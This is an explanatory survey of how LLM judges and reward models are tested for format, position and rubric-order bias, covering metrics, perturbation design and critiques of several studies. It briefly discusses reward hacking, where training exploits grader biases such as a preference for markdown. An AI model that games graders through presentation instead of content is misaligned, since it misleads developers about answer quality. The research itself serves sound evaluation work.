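# Formatting and presentation perturbations in testing LLM judges and reward models

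## How graders score answers, and where presentation enters

Developers use language models to grade the answers of other language models. A grader is any model that scores an answer or compares two answers. Its verdicts appear in leaderboards and test reports, and in training they serve as the reward that the model learns to increase. The verdicts should depend on the content of the answers. Researchers check this with presentation perturbations, which are edits that change the layout, markup or order of the grader's input without changing the content of the answers.

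Suppose someone asks why a home-baked loaf came out dense, and a model answers:

> A dense loaf usually comes from old yeast, too little rising time, too much flour or a cool oven.

Here is the same answer in markdown, a plain-text notation in which a hyphen at the start of a line marks a bullet and double asterisks mark bold type:

> **A dense loaf usually comes from:**
>
> - old yeast
> - too little rising time
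> - too much flour
> - a cool oven

The two versions give the same four causes in the same order, so their content gives a grader no reason to score them differently. The grader's input still differs, because a language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. Hyphens, asterisks and line breaks are tokens like any others, and no built-in step separates them from the content.

Answers from real systems rarely differ only in presentation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from preferences, gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single plain sentence typical of an early model, and the other is a modern answer with headings, numbered steps and bullets. The modern answer also contains more advice, such as getting morning light and seeing a clinician if the problem persists. A grader that preferred it might be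 rewarding the layout or the extra advice, and the preference alone would not show which, so a test of presentation has to hold the content fixed.

### What each kind of grader takes in and puts out

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. In their survey of the field, *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this process as $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where $J$ is the judge, the $C_i$ are the candidate answers and $R$ is the result. In pointwise grading, $n = 1$ and the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, $n = 2$ and the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie.

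A widely used pairwise prompt comes from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, and Lambert reproduces it. The judge receives instructions, the user's question and two answers labelled A and B. It writes a short explanation and ends with a letter for A, B or a tie. The instructions tell it to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but don't mention markup. They also tell it to consider helpfulness and "level of detail", so it could count a tidy layout in an answer's favour.

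For pointwise grading, the set-up of Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, is typical: a template holds one question and one answer, and the judge returns a number from 1 to 10. Anyone who wants to compare two answers this way subtracts scores from separate calls. The choice of method affects how a lean toward bullets would show up. On a ten-point scale a slight lean can disappear in the rounding, while in a pairwise comparison of two near-equal answers it can decide the verdict. (A typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed verdict in one pass without writing text, would register the lean as a shift in those probabilities.)

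A reward model also starts as a language model, but developers train it on preference data to give an answer a numerical score, which then serves as the reward when training another model. They usually add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number. The reward model takes the user's prompt and a single answer as input and outputs a score without an explanation.

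The training data, however, consists of pairs in which a person or another model has marked the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model connects the pairs to the scores. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B the logistic function of their score difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, a loss that falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. If markdown added half a point to any answer, it would not affect a comparison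 where both answers used it, but it would raise an answer's chance from 50% to 62% against an otherwise equal answer without it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions and notes that practice often violates them. The formula assumes that preferences are transitive and independent across pairs, that a single number for each answer determines them, and that only the difference between two such numbers matters. The single-number assumption is the most relevant to presentation. A reward model combines everything it has learned to favour into one score, so the score alone doesn't show how much came from the content and how much from the bullets. Separating the two requires scoring a second version of the answer with the same content but different formatting.

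Many graders also work from a rubric, a written list of criteria, or of score levels with descriptions, that the grader must apply. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common arrangement. An LLM judge receives the question, one answer and the criteria, and returns yes or no for each criterion. A formula then combines the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. When all the weights are positive, as they were in the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the formula is

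$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. (A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and the answer earns credit for avoiding it.) Yes-or-no verdicts make the reward move in jumps. Take a rubric with weights 5, 3 and 2, and let the lightest criterion ask for a clear explanation. If the judge passes the bulleted bread answer on all three and fails the prose version on clarity, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. Had the layout swung the heaviest criterion instead, the gap would have been half the scale.

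### Where presentation can enter

Each kind of grader is open to presentation effects only through what its input contains.

| Grader | Input | Output | Markup and layout | Order of answers | Order within the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, pairwise | Question, two answers | A, B or tie | Yes | Yes | If the prompt includes a rubric |
| LLM judge, pointwise | Question, one answer | Score | Yes | No | If the prompt includes a rubric |
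| Rubric grader, one answer at a time | Question, one answer, criteria | Yes or no per criterion, combined into a score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward model | Prompt, one answer | Score | Yes | No | No |

Every grader receives an answer's markup and layout, because they are part of its text. Format bias is a systematic change in score caused by markup or layout when the content stays the same. The order of answers matters only when one prompt contains both. Li and colleagues report that changing the order alone can alter an LLM judge's ranking. Position bias is a systematic preference for the answer in one position.

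The rubric is easier to overlook because it is part of the test rather than the answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that a rubric is itself prompt text, and that its wording, formatting and required output layout can all affect the scores. A grader has a rubric order bias if its scores change with the order of the criteria or with whether the scale runs from worst to best or from best to worst.

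The reward model's row has "No" for answer order because the model scores each answer separately. It computes $r_A$ from the prompt and answer A alone, and computes $r_B$ in the same way from answer B. Swapping the two answers only reverses the sign of the difference between the scores, so the probabilities for A and B still add up to one and the same answer still wins. An LLM judge in a pairwise comparison processes both answers in one text, one after the other, so its verdict may change when their order is swapped.

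The guarantee does not extend to format. The hyphens and asterisks are part of answer A, so they are in the reward model's input when it computes $r_A$, regardless of B. If annotators chose formatted answers more often than plain ones, for whatever reason, training can also lower the model's loss by making it add to the score for markup. Judging in both orders, the standard remedy for position bias, cannot remove this extra score, because the answer contains the same markup in either position.

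### Same content, same score

Xu and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let $x$ be the judge's input, $s(x)$ the score, and $T$ an edit that preserves the factual content and logical structure of the answer. An unbiased judge then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

The requirement applies to the expected score because an LLM judge can score the same input differently on different runs, so one changed score proves little. The paper's edits include prefixing an answer with "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" and appending a note that 92% of reviewers found it helpful. None of these edits changes the layout, but the same requirement applies to markup. In a pairwise comparison, the judge should declare a tie between two versions of one answer, or at least not systematically prefer either.

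The cleanest tests leave the answer itself unchanged. *Same Text, Different Filename* (November 2026) had LLM judges repeatedly score identical texts under filenames that suggested different authors. The consistent effect was small but detectable, and it favoured human authors over language models. Larger effects depended on the particular text and label, and their variability partly masked the consistent one. A judge's scores can therefore shift on many individual texts, in opposite directions, while the average shift stays close to zero.

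With markup, it is harder to be sure that the edit preserves the content. The bread answer keeps its content when converted because none of its four causes depends on another. An argument whose points are connected by "because" and "unless" may lose those connections when split into bullets. The grader would then be right to give the bulleted version a lower score, and the test would be flawed.

Even a faithful edit may deserve a different score, most clearly when the user has asked for a particular format, such as a table or text without markup to paste into a form. Rubrics sometimes make format part of the task too. Lambert prints a rubric for a request to suggest museum artifacts. It includes items on the number and origin of the artifacts, one on good organisation, and another on consistency of "style and format". Under such a rubric, invariance applies to each criterion separately. A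 change of layout may properly change the verdict on organisation, but it should not change the verdict on whether the answer names five artifacts.

Structure that nobody asked for can also make an answer easier to use. Numbered steps help a reader who is typing commands, and Lambert holds that the way an answer presents information is crucial to how people learn from it. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) offers some evidence that judges respond to this. Soumik gave five models of the 2024–25 generation pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and scored their preferences from −1 (always prose) to +1 (always markdown). Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.00 on mathematics and factual questions and 0.00 on creative writing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from +1.00 on mathematics to +0.25 on creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability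 on technical material. Each figure rests on only twenty verdicts, but the pattern is what one would expect if structure helps with some kinds of answer and not others.

Usefulness probably doesn't explain the whole preference. On thirty of the pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to measure the gap precisely. Still, when readers are almost evenly split, a judge that picks markdown every time is hard to defend as a measure of what they find useful. The exception covers a difference that the user's request or the reader's convenience can justify, and a tester has to argue for it case by case.

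### When the score becomes a reward

A biased reward changes the model that produces the next answers, whereas a biased score in a report misstates only one result. In each round of training, the model writes answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The standard objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. Lambert shows that under this objective, each answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the bulleted version of an answer scores 0.2 higher than the prose version, Bradley-Terry gives it a barely visible 55% preference in a single comparison. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, full optimisation multiplies the odds of bullets over prose by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so a model that started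 out choosing bullets 10% of the time would end up choosing them about 45% of the time. Other kinds of grader error can grow in the same way. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader and tracked the criteria that the grader newly credited. The share of these that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Those errors concerned missing or imprecise content rather than layout, but models do seem to learn format readily from such rewards. In a small training run with rubric scores, *Autorubric* (2026) found the largest gains on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria on content and facts remained unmet.

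## Building a presentation test and measuring the effect

A presentation test measures how much a grader's verdicts change when the same content is presented differently. The tester collects answers, makes a second version of each with different markup, layout or order, checks that nothing else changed, and has the grader judge both versions. Swapping two answers is easy because the program that assembles the prompt can reorder them without changing their text. Changing only the markup is harder, and a mistake there can produce an effect unrelated to formatting.

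### Making the second version

A tester can remove markup from formatted answers or add it to plain ones. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) introduce *RATE*, a method for finding out what reward models respond to. They estimate the effect of removing a property separately from the effect of adding it, and find that the two can differ substantially. With markup, one plausible reason is that models tend to format the answers that suit it, so removing the numbers from installation steps may lower the score more than adding bullets to an anecdote raises it.

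A practical advantage of removing formatting is that fixed rules can do it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used rules to strip formatting and several other habits from 46,500 model outputs, keeping the remaining text word for word. The formatting rule changed 66.6% of the outputs, and validation found no case where it had removed content. The rule for disclaimers was less exact, since a program can recognise formatting marks more reliably than disclaimers. Only 87% of the sentences it deleted were disclaimers.

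Rules don't produce ordinary prose, though. Deleting the asterisks and hyphens from the bulleted bread answer leaves an opening line and four phrases on separate lines. The prose version joins the same phrases with commas and an "or", so getting there takes some rewriting, and for more than a few answers that usually means using a language model. *SteerRM* (2026), which studies format bias in reward models, gives the model as little freedom as possible. The model writes a markdown answer and then derives a plain one by deleting only the markdown syntax, under instructions not to paraphrase or add anything. A pattern-matching program confirms that the first text contains markdown and the second contains none. (That catches a leftover asterisk but not a changed word.)

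With more freedom, models make changes that nobody asked for. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to alter whether a film review began with a vowel and to leave everything else alone, but it also corrected the spelling. One review full of typos had a reward of −7.6, and the rewritten version had −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to restore the opening vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. The two-point gain therefore came from the spelling, but a comparison of the original with the first rewrite would have attributed it to the opening letter.

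Spelling changes could also confound a markdown test of an LLM judge. If the model that adds bullets also corrects spelling, the judge's preference for clean text will look like a preference for bullets. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added typos to judges' inputs and found that, at a realistic rate, they flipped 1.2% of verdicts for a Gemma model and 10.7% for a Llama model.

A model that rewrites answers for a test can also get the length wrong or change the content. To test length, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers, but 16 of the "expansions" were shorter than the originals. Soumik therefore counted tokens and scored each pair by which answer was actually longer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, had a model pad scientific claims with harmless filler, but it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something not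 in the evidence. For 67.4% of 46 items, at least two of the three human annotators thought that one version claimed more than the other. Three revisions of the prompt did not fix this, but a program that rejected any text containing a phrase from a fixed list reduced the share to 10.9%.

When only a model can make the edit, Reber and colleagues propose rewriting twice. For markup, a model would turn a markdown answer into plain text and then turn that plain text back into markdown. The tester discards the original and compares the two rewrites. Both contain the model's spelling corrections, so the effect of those corrections cancels out.

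In a test where the true effect of the opening letter should have been close to zero, double rewriting gave an estimate near zero, while the estimate from single rewriting moved further from zero as the reviews contained more typos. Making both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60. The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the property under test. The first assumption is doubtful for markup, because a model writing bullets may cut connecting words that a model writing prose would add.

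### Checking that the content survived

A program can first check that both versions have the same wording by stripping the markup and comparing the remaining words in order. A match rules out paraphrasing. Human readers still need to look for changes in meaning that this comparison misses. For example, flattening a list can make an exception seem to apply to every item.

The number of pairs checked limits what the check can establish. In *SteerRM*, people audited 50 random pairs and found no change of meaning. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number checked), a clean result on 50 pairs is compatible with up to about 6% of pairs being faulty. *Brittlebench* (2026), which alters benchmark questions rather than answers, got a much tighter bound by adding a model to the human check. Experts read 35 samples for each combination of benchmark and edit, and GPT-5 read a total of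 2,400. GPT-5 found five that had lost information needed for the answer and agreed with the experts 94% of the time.

Format edits seem to be among the less likely to change a response's meaning. In Chen and colleagues' study, all three annotators agreed that none of the 20 format edits had changed the meaning. Agreement was so low for padding and elaboration that the researchers dropped both from the analysis.

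A presentation test should also include some edits that ought to change the verdict, because a judge that gives every answer a 7 will pass any test made up only of harmless edits. Chen and colleagues included both kinds when they tested seven LLM judges that had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Reformatting the claim changed only 2.9% of verdicts, but making it broader or more confident than the evidence allowed changed just 31.9%. The first figure is low partly because they had set the thresholds so that judges kept at least 90% of verdicts under harmless edits. Some of the judges' apparent resistance to formatting was therefore a general tendency to keep the same verdict after any edit.

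### Where each version appears

In a pairwise comparison, the formatted answer has to appear in each position equally often. If the markdown version always comes first, a judge that favors the first answer will seem to favor markdown. Soumik's markdown pairs originally had this problem, and a revision added a copy of each pair with the order reversed.

The mistake is common enough to appear in published benchmarks. *JudgeSense* (2026) is the corrected version of a benchmark in which the right answer always came first, so a judge could get a perfect score by replying "A" to everything. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff found the same ordering in CALM, an established benchmark of judge biases, and shuffled the pairs so that the better answer came first in half of them.

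Shuffling the answer order requires no extra calls and balances the slots across the whole set. Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls but also shows which verdicts depend on the order. The tester then has to translate the letters back into answers, because a judge that replies "A" both times has picked a different answer each time, while one that replies "A" and then "B" has picked the same answer twice. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also converts probabilities, so that after a swap, a probability $p$ for the answer labelled A becomes $1-p$ for the answer that was originally A.

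### The measures on 100 pairs

Suppose a tester has 100 answers, each in a markdown and a plain version. Two LLM judges each compare the two versions of every answer in both orders, so each judge returns 200 verdicts.

| Result over the two orders | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown version wins both times | 45 pairs | 45 pairs |
| Plain version wins both times | 15 pairs | 15 pairs |
| Tie both times | 10 pairs | 10 pairs |
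| Whichever version is first wins both times | 15 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Whichever version is second wins both times | 15 pairs | 0 pairs |

The **win rate** of the markdown version is the share of verdicts in its favour. It wins both verdicts on 45 pairs and one of the two on the 30 pairs where the verdict follows the slot. That is 120 of 200 verdicts, or 60%, for both judges. The plain version wins 30%, and 10% are ties. Some testers count a tie as half a win, which would raise the markdown version's win rate to 65%, so a reported win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

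The **signed bias score** avoids that ambiguity. Soumik defines it as

$$b = P(\text{prefers target}) - P(\text{prefers the other})$$

where the target here is the markdown version. A tie pulls the score toward zero. Both judges get 0.60 − 0.30 = +0.30.

Without the mirrored copies, a tester would measure Judge 2's preference for markdown as either twice its real size or zero, depending on the order used. If the markdown version always came first, the judge would pick markdown 75 times and plain text 15 times, for a score of +0.60. If it always came second, each version would win 45 times, for a score of zero.

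The **flip rate** is the share of verdicts that a perturbation changes. Here the perturbation is the swap, which changes each judge's preferred version on 30 of the 100 pairs, so both judges have a flip rate of 30%.

**Average position bias** is $|P(\text{first wins}) - 0.5|$, computed here without ties. A pair with a consistent winner adds one win to each slot, so it cancels out. Judge 1 favours the first slot in 15 pairs and the second slot in another 15, and these also cancel out. The first slot wins 90 of its 180 decided verdicts, so the bias is zero. For Judge 2, the first slot wins 120 of 180, so the bias is 0.17.

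Judge 1 thus has a flip rate of 30% but no position bias on average. The order may affect its verdicts in opposite directions on different pairs. Or the judge may answer close pairs more or less at random, in which case the swap doesn't cause the flips.

The tester can tell these apart by sending the same prompts again. Suppose the tester repeats the 100 prompts in their original order, and Judge 1 changes 24 verdicts while Judge 2 changes 2. The **excess** is the flip rate under the perturbation minus the flip rate on repetition, which is 30 − 24 = 6 points for Judge 1 and 30 − 2 = 28 points for Judge 2. Most of Judge 1's flips would probably have happened without any swap. If Judge 1 had repeated every verdict, its excess would have been 30 points, and its average position bias would still have been zero.

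| Measure | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the markdown version | 60% | 60% |
| Signed bias score for markdown | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Flip rate when the order changes | 30% | 30% |
| Distance of P(first wins) from 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Flip rate when the same prompt is repeated | 24% | 2% |
| Excess | 6 points | 28 points |

The repetition is still necessary when a judge's temperature is set to zero, which is meant to make it always pick the likeliest next token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four judges at this setting on fixed model versions, running three benchmarks ten times each. The flip rate per item ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers therefore have to measure the noise for each judge and can't borrow a figure from another model.

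To measure a flip rate for markup, the tester asks the judge to compare two different answers, records the verdict, reformats one answer and asks again. The tester then calculates the flip rate as before. For a pointwise judge or a reward model, the average score difference between the original and reformatted versions replaces the signed bias score.

### How many pairs a test needs

The +0.30 comes from 100 answers, and another 100 would give a somewhat different number. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate how different. A program randomly draws 100 pairs from the set, with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval, which for Judge 1's signed score would run from about 0.16 to 0.44. The program has to draw whole pairs because the two verdicts on a pair tend to agree, so they carry less information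 than two verdicts on separate pairs. Treating all 200 verdicts as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many pairs, and estimating Judge 1's score to within ±0.05 would take nearly 800. If three of ten pairs flip, the 95% interval for the flip rate runs from about 11% to 60%. Soumik calculated that 400 pairs were enough to detect a change of 4 to 5 percentage points in a judge's agreement with human labels, but warned against reading a non-significant result at that sample size as proof of no effect.

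Lukassen and colleagues use a permutation test for the excess. If a swap has no effect, sending the swapped prompt is equivalent to sending the same item again, so the labels "repeated" and "swapped" on the two later answers should be interchangeable. The test randomly shuffles these labels within each item and recomputes the excess, 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an excess at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

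In the invented example, suppose 14 of Judge 1's verdicts changed both times, 10 changed only on repetition and 16 changed only after the swap. About a third of shuffles would then produce a gap of six points or more, so the excess could easily be chance. If both of the verdicts that Judge 2 changed on repetition also changed after the swap, then 28 changed only after the swap and none only on repetition, and almost no shuffles would produce a gap that large.

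A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter, especially with a judge whose verdicts almost never change by chance. Lukassen and colleagues therefore call an effect a bias only when the whole 95% interval of the excess lies above 5 points. In their results for typed decision models, 81 of 88 combinations of a model and a test had a statistically significant excess, but only 43 met this rule. Judge 2 would also meet it, with an interval from about 19 to 37 points. Judge 1's interval runs from −4 to 16, so its excess may or may not be above 5 points. The researchers acknowledge that the 5-point threshold is a judgment call, and they also report counts for thresholds of 2 and 10 points.

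### The Judge Reliability Harness

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool from the research organisation RAND that automates most of these steps. Given a benchmark and a judge, the tool generates edited answers, lets a person accept, correct or reject them, runs the judge and reports how often the judge was right. Some edits, such as rewriting an answer so that it breaks the rubric, should change the verdict. Others should not, including three that affect only the layout: adding or removing blank lines between paragraphs, inserting clusters of spaces within lines, and indenting the starts of lines. The tool also paraphrases answers, makes them longer or shorter, and sends unchanged answers to the judge repeatedly.

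The RAND team tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The layout edits were included in three benchmarks, Persuade, HarmBench and FORTRESS. In Persuade, the judge scores school essays from 1 to 6, while in the other two it mostly answers yes or no about harmful content. The team selected ten samples from each benchmark, though HarmBench may have had fifteen, since scores such as 53.3% and 93.3% are multiples of one fifteenth. GPT-4o mini wrote the edits, Gemini 3 Pro checked them, and human reviewers accepted them unchanged.

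Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do. They call this asymmetry "concerning" because models format their answers differently. Their averages over the four judges follow.

| Benchmark | Layout edit 1 | Layout edit 2 | Layout edit 3 | Paraphrase | Unchanged, sent again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 35.0% | 52.5% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 37.5% |
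| HarmBench | 61.7% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% | 68.2% |
| FORTRESS | 72.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 57.5% | 83.3% |

Every layout edit scores below paraphrase on Persuade and HarmBench, as the conclusion says, but the order is reversed by a wide margin on FORTRESS.

The larger problem is that the percentages show how often the judge's score matched a target label, the score expected for that item, but don't show whether the judge's score changed. If the judge gives a 3 to an essay with a target of 4, both before and after someone adds blank lines, the harness counts a failure even though the edit had no effect. If the blank lines had moved the score from 3 to 4, the harness would have counted a success.

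In the last column, where nothing had changed, the judges matched the target only 37.5% of the time on Persuade. Two of the layout edits scored higher than that, and the third scored 2.5 points lower, a difference of one verdict in forty. So the layout scores on the essays are low mostly because the judges already disagreed with the labels. Paraphrase scored 60%, which is 22.5 points above plain repetition, but rewording an essay can't make a judge steadier than leaving it alone. Perhaps GPT-4o mini improved the students' prose, as GPT-4o did with the film reviews, and this happened to bring the judges closer to the targets.

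Even the ranking on Persuade depends on how one counts misses. The paper also reports each judge's average distance from the target in points on the six-point scale. Averaged over the four judges, paraphrase did more damage by this measure (0.95) than the second and third layout edits (0.50 and 0.68). The first layout edit stands out, at 1.30 points against 0.83 for repetition, and the error grew for three of the four judges. This effect may be real, but the test used only ten essays, so a larger one is needed to check it.

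The conclusion has its best support on HarmBench, where all three layout edits fall 6.5 to 18.2 points below repetition and paraphrase comes out slightly above it. On FORTRESS, the layout edits lose between 1 and 11 points, while paraphrase loses 26. The tables suggest that layout can disturb these judges on some tasks, but they don't establish that it disturbs them more than paraphrase does. The ICLR abstract for *Judge Reliability Harness* makes the more modest claim, listing formatting, paraphrasing and verbosity side by side as changes that can cause failures.

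### Comparing a judge with itself

The excess avoids the harness's problem because no label enters into it. Lukassen and colleagues compare every verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original prompt. Their robustness rate, $RR$, is the share of verdicts that survive the perturbation, and their consistency rate, $CR$, is the share that survive a plain repetition. Then

$$E = (1 - RR) - (1 - CR) = CR - RR$$

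A judge that gives the essay a 3 every time has an excess of zero, whether the label is 3 or 4. The excess is also near zero for a judge whose score varies between 3 and 4, if it varies equally often with and without the blank lines.

Leaving out the second subtraction can reverse a comparison between graders. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models and five LLM judges from 2026 on the same prompts, with edits such as swapped answers and fake citations, but not markup. The typical typed decision model looked steadier than the typical LLM judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by the robustness rate alone, but in only three when measured by the excess. Most of the typed decision models almost never change a verdict by chance, and this low noise had made them look steadier on the robustness rate.

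The subtraction errs on the side of caution. Imagine a judge that changes 10% of its verdicts by chance and an edit that by itself would change 20 of 100. If the two are independent, chance turns about 2 of those 20 back again, and it also changes about 8 of the other 80. The tester sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, against 10 on repetition, and reports an excess of 16 points where the true effect is 20. In general, with two possible verdicts and a true effect $q$,

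$$E = q\,(2\,CR - 1)$$

so the shortfall disappears for a perfectly consistent judge and grows with the noise. If chance and the edit tend to hit the same close calls, the shortfall is larger still. The excess doesn't overstate the effect, as long as chance changes verdicts equally often on edited and unedited prompts. *JudgeSense*, which also subtracts a judge's own noise when it measures the effect of rewording the prompt, runs into the same limit. A judge that already disagrees with itself has less agreement left to lose, so the benchmark does not interpret results for judges whose agreement on repetition is below 0.90.

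The excess also doesn't measure direction. If adding bullets moved ten verdicts toward the bulleted answer and ten away from it, the excess could be 20 points while the average preference for bullets was zero, so a test of markup also needs the signed score. Repeating the originals adds relatively few calls when each original has many edits. Lukassen and colleagues repeated 972 original prompts in a run of 15,195, about 6% of the total. With only one edit per answer, the repeat raises the number of calls from two to three.

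## Markdown, lists and headings in front of LLM judges

Soumik ran the most direct test of whether LLM judges favour markdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, ten on each of five topics, and wrote each answer in both markdown and plain prose. Five judges compared the two versions in both orders, giving 100 verdicts per judge. Soumik used a short prompt to ask them for a reason and a verdict of A, B or tie. The table shows the judges' signed bias scores, which are positive when a judge favours markdown.

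| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Instruction following | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
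| **All topics** | **+0.76** | **+0.72** | **+0.68** | **+0.40** | **+0.10** |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown. If Gemini 2.5 Pro declared no ties, its +0.76 means it picked markdown 88 times out of 100. Fifty questions are too few to rank the top three judges. GPT-4o's +0.10 could easily be chance, and it averages a lean toward markdown on facts and mathematics with a lean toward prose in creative writing.

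A preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result for Claude, which leaned slightly toward the shorter ones (−0.12) when Soumik gave the judges short answers alongside padded versions. Llama's result is less clear, because it preferred longer answers (+0.44) about as strongly as it preferred markdown. Differences in content are harder to rule out. Soumik describes no check that the markdown and prose versions matched in content, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the "expansions" of short answers, which often came out shorter than the originals.

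### The comparison with human readers

Two people, Soumik and a volunteer, each compared 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. Soumik left out the answers of a third person, who picked "Response 1" all 30 times. Of the two annotators, one chose markdown for 63% of the pairs and the other for 50%, or 57% overall. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

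Soumik puts the 95% interval for the human figure at about 13 points either way, so its upper end is 70%. Both Gemini judges and Claude are well above that. Llama is near that limit, but it declared ties on about a quarter of the pairs, while the annotators never did. When Llama picked a winner, it picked markdown 22 times out of 23.

The interval accounts for the small number of verdicts but not for the fact that only two people gave them, one of whom had designed the study. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as if each had tossed a coin.

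The judges' percentages may also be a little high. All of them are multiples of 1/30, which suggests they are based on one verdict per pair, probably in the original order with markdown first. Llama's signed score on these 30 pairs is +0.70, compared with +0.40 on the full set in both orders.

The two annotators saw the Markdown rendered as headings and bold type, while the judges received the raw hashes and asterisks. Markdown should appeal more when rendered, which makes the annotators' near indifference to it more telling.

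The check therefore makes it unlikely that most readers share the Gemini judges' near-unanimous preference. It can't show whether there is a gap on mathematics, where structure is most likely to help readers, because the sample probably contained only about six mathematics pairs.

### Separate elements and single-answer scoring

Soumik tested the markdown elements together, so the scores don't show whether the judges respond to the headings, the bullets or the bold type. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French chatbot arena, estimates the association between each element and human votes and finds the strongest one for bold. Zhang and colleagues looked at some elements separately with GPT-4 in 2024, but no published study appears to have done so with judges from 2025 or 2026. For these newer judges, there seems to be no evidence at all on the separate effects of headings, tables or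 the choice between numbers and bullets.

Part of the reason may be that the standard catalogue of biases leaves out markup. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the twelve biases in the CALM benchmark, which range from fake citations to emotional tone, and later studies that reuse CALM leave out markup too.

Only whitespace has been tested separately on fairly recent judges, in the RAND harness. The first layout edit, which stood out on the essays, affected some judges more than others. In Dev and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 0.9 points larger after this edit than on plain repetition, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.8 points larger, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.1 points smaller. Claude's error was smaller after the other two layout edits than on plain repetition, so it is hard to say that spacing caused any of these differences.

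Tools exist for testing formatting one element at a time. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that makes small edits on request, such as turning numbered list markers into dashes, breaking lines at a fixed width, wrapping text in a code block or stripping all markdown. A tester could remove one element at a time from a fully formatted answer, then add one at a time to the plain version. Both directions are necessary because bold type might matter a lot in an otherwise plain answer but hardly at all in one with five headings.

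Even less evidence exists on single-answer scoring. The tests that compare markdown with plain text all use pairs, and no published study appears to have had an LLM judge score Soumik's two versions separately, with or without a rubric. The nearest results come from RAND's whitespace edits and the reformatted scientific claims that Chen and colleagues tested. Neither shows whether a judge gives a bulleted answer an extra point out of ten. Testing with a rubric would be especially informative because it would show whether markdown affects only the clarity score or also the accuracy score.

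### When formatting reverses a verdict on content

A formatting preference does limited harm if it only breaks ties between equally good answers, but it is more serious if it makes a judge pick the worse one. Wu and Aji (2025) found something similar in *Style Over Substance*, though they didn't test markup. Among deliberately flawed answers, those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

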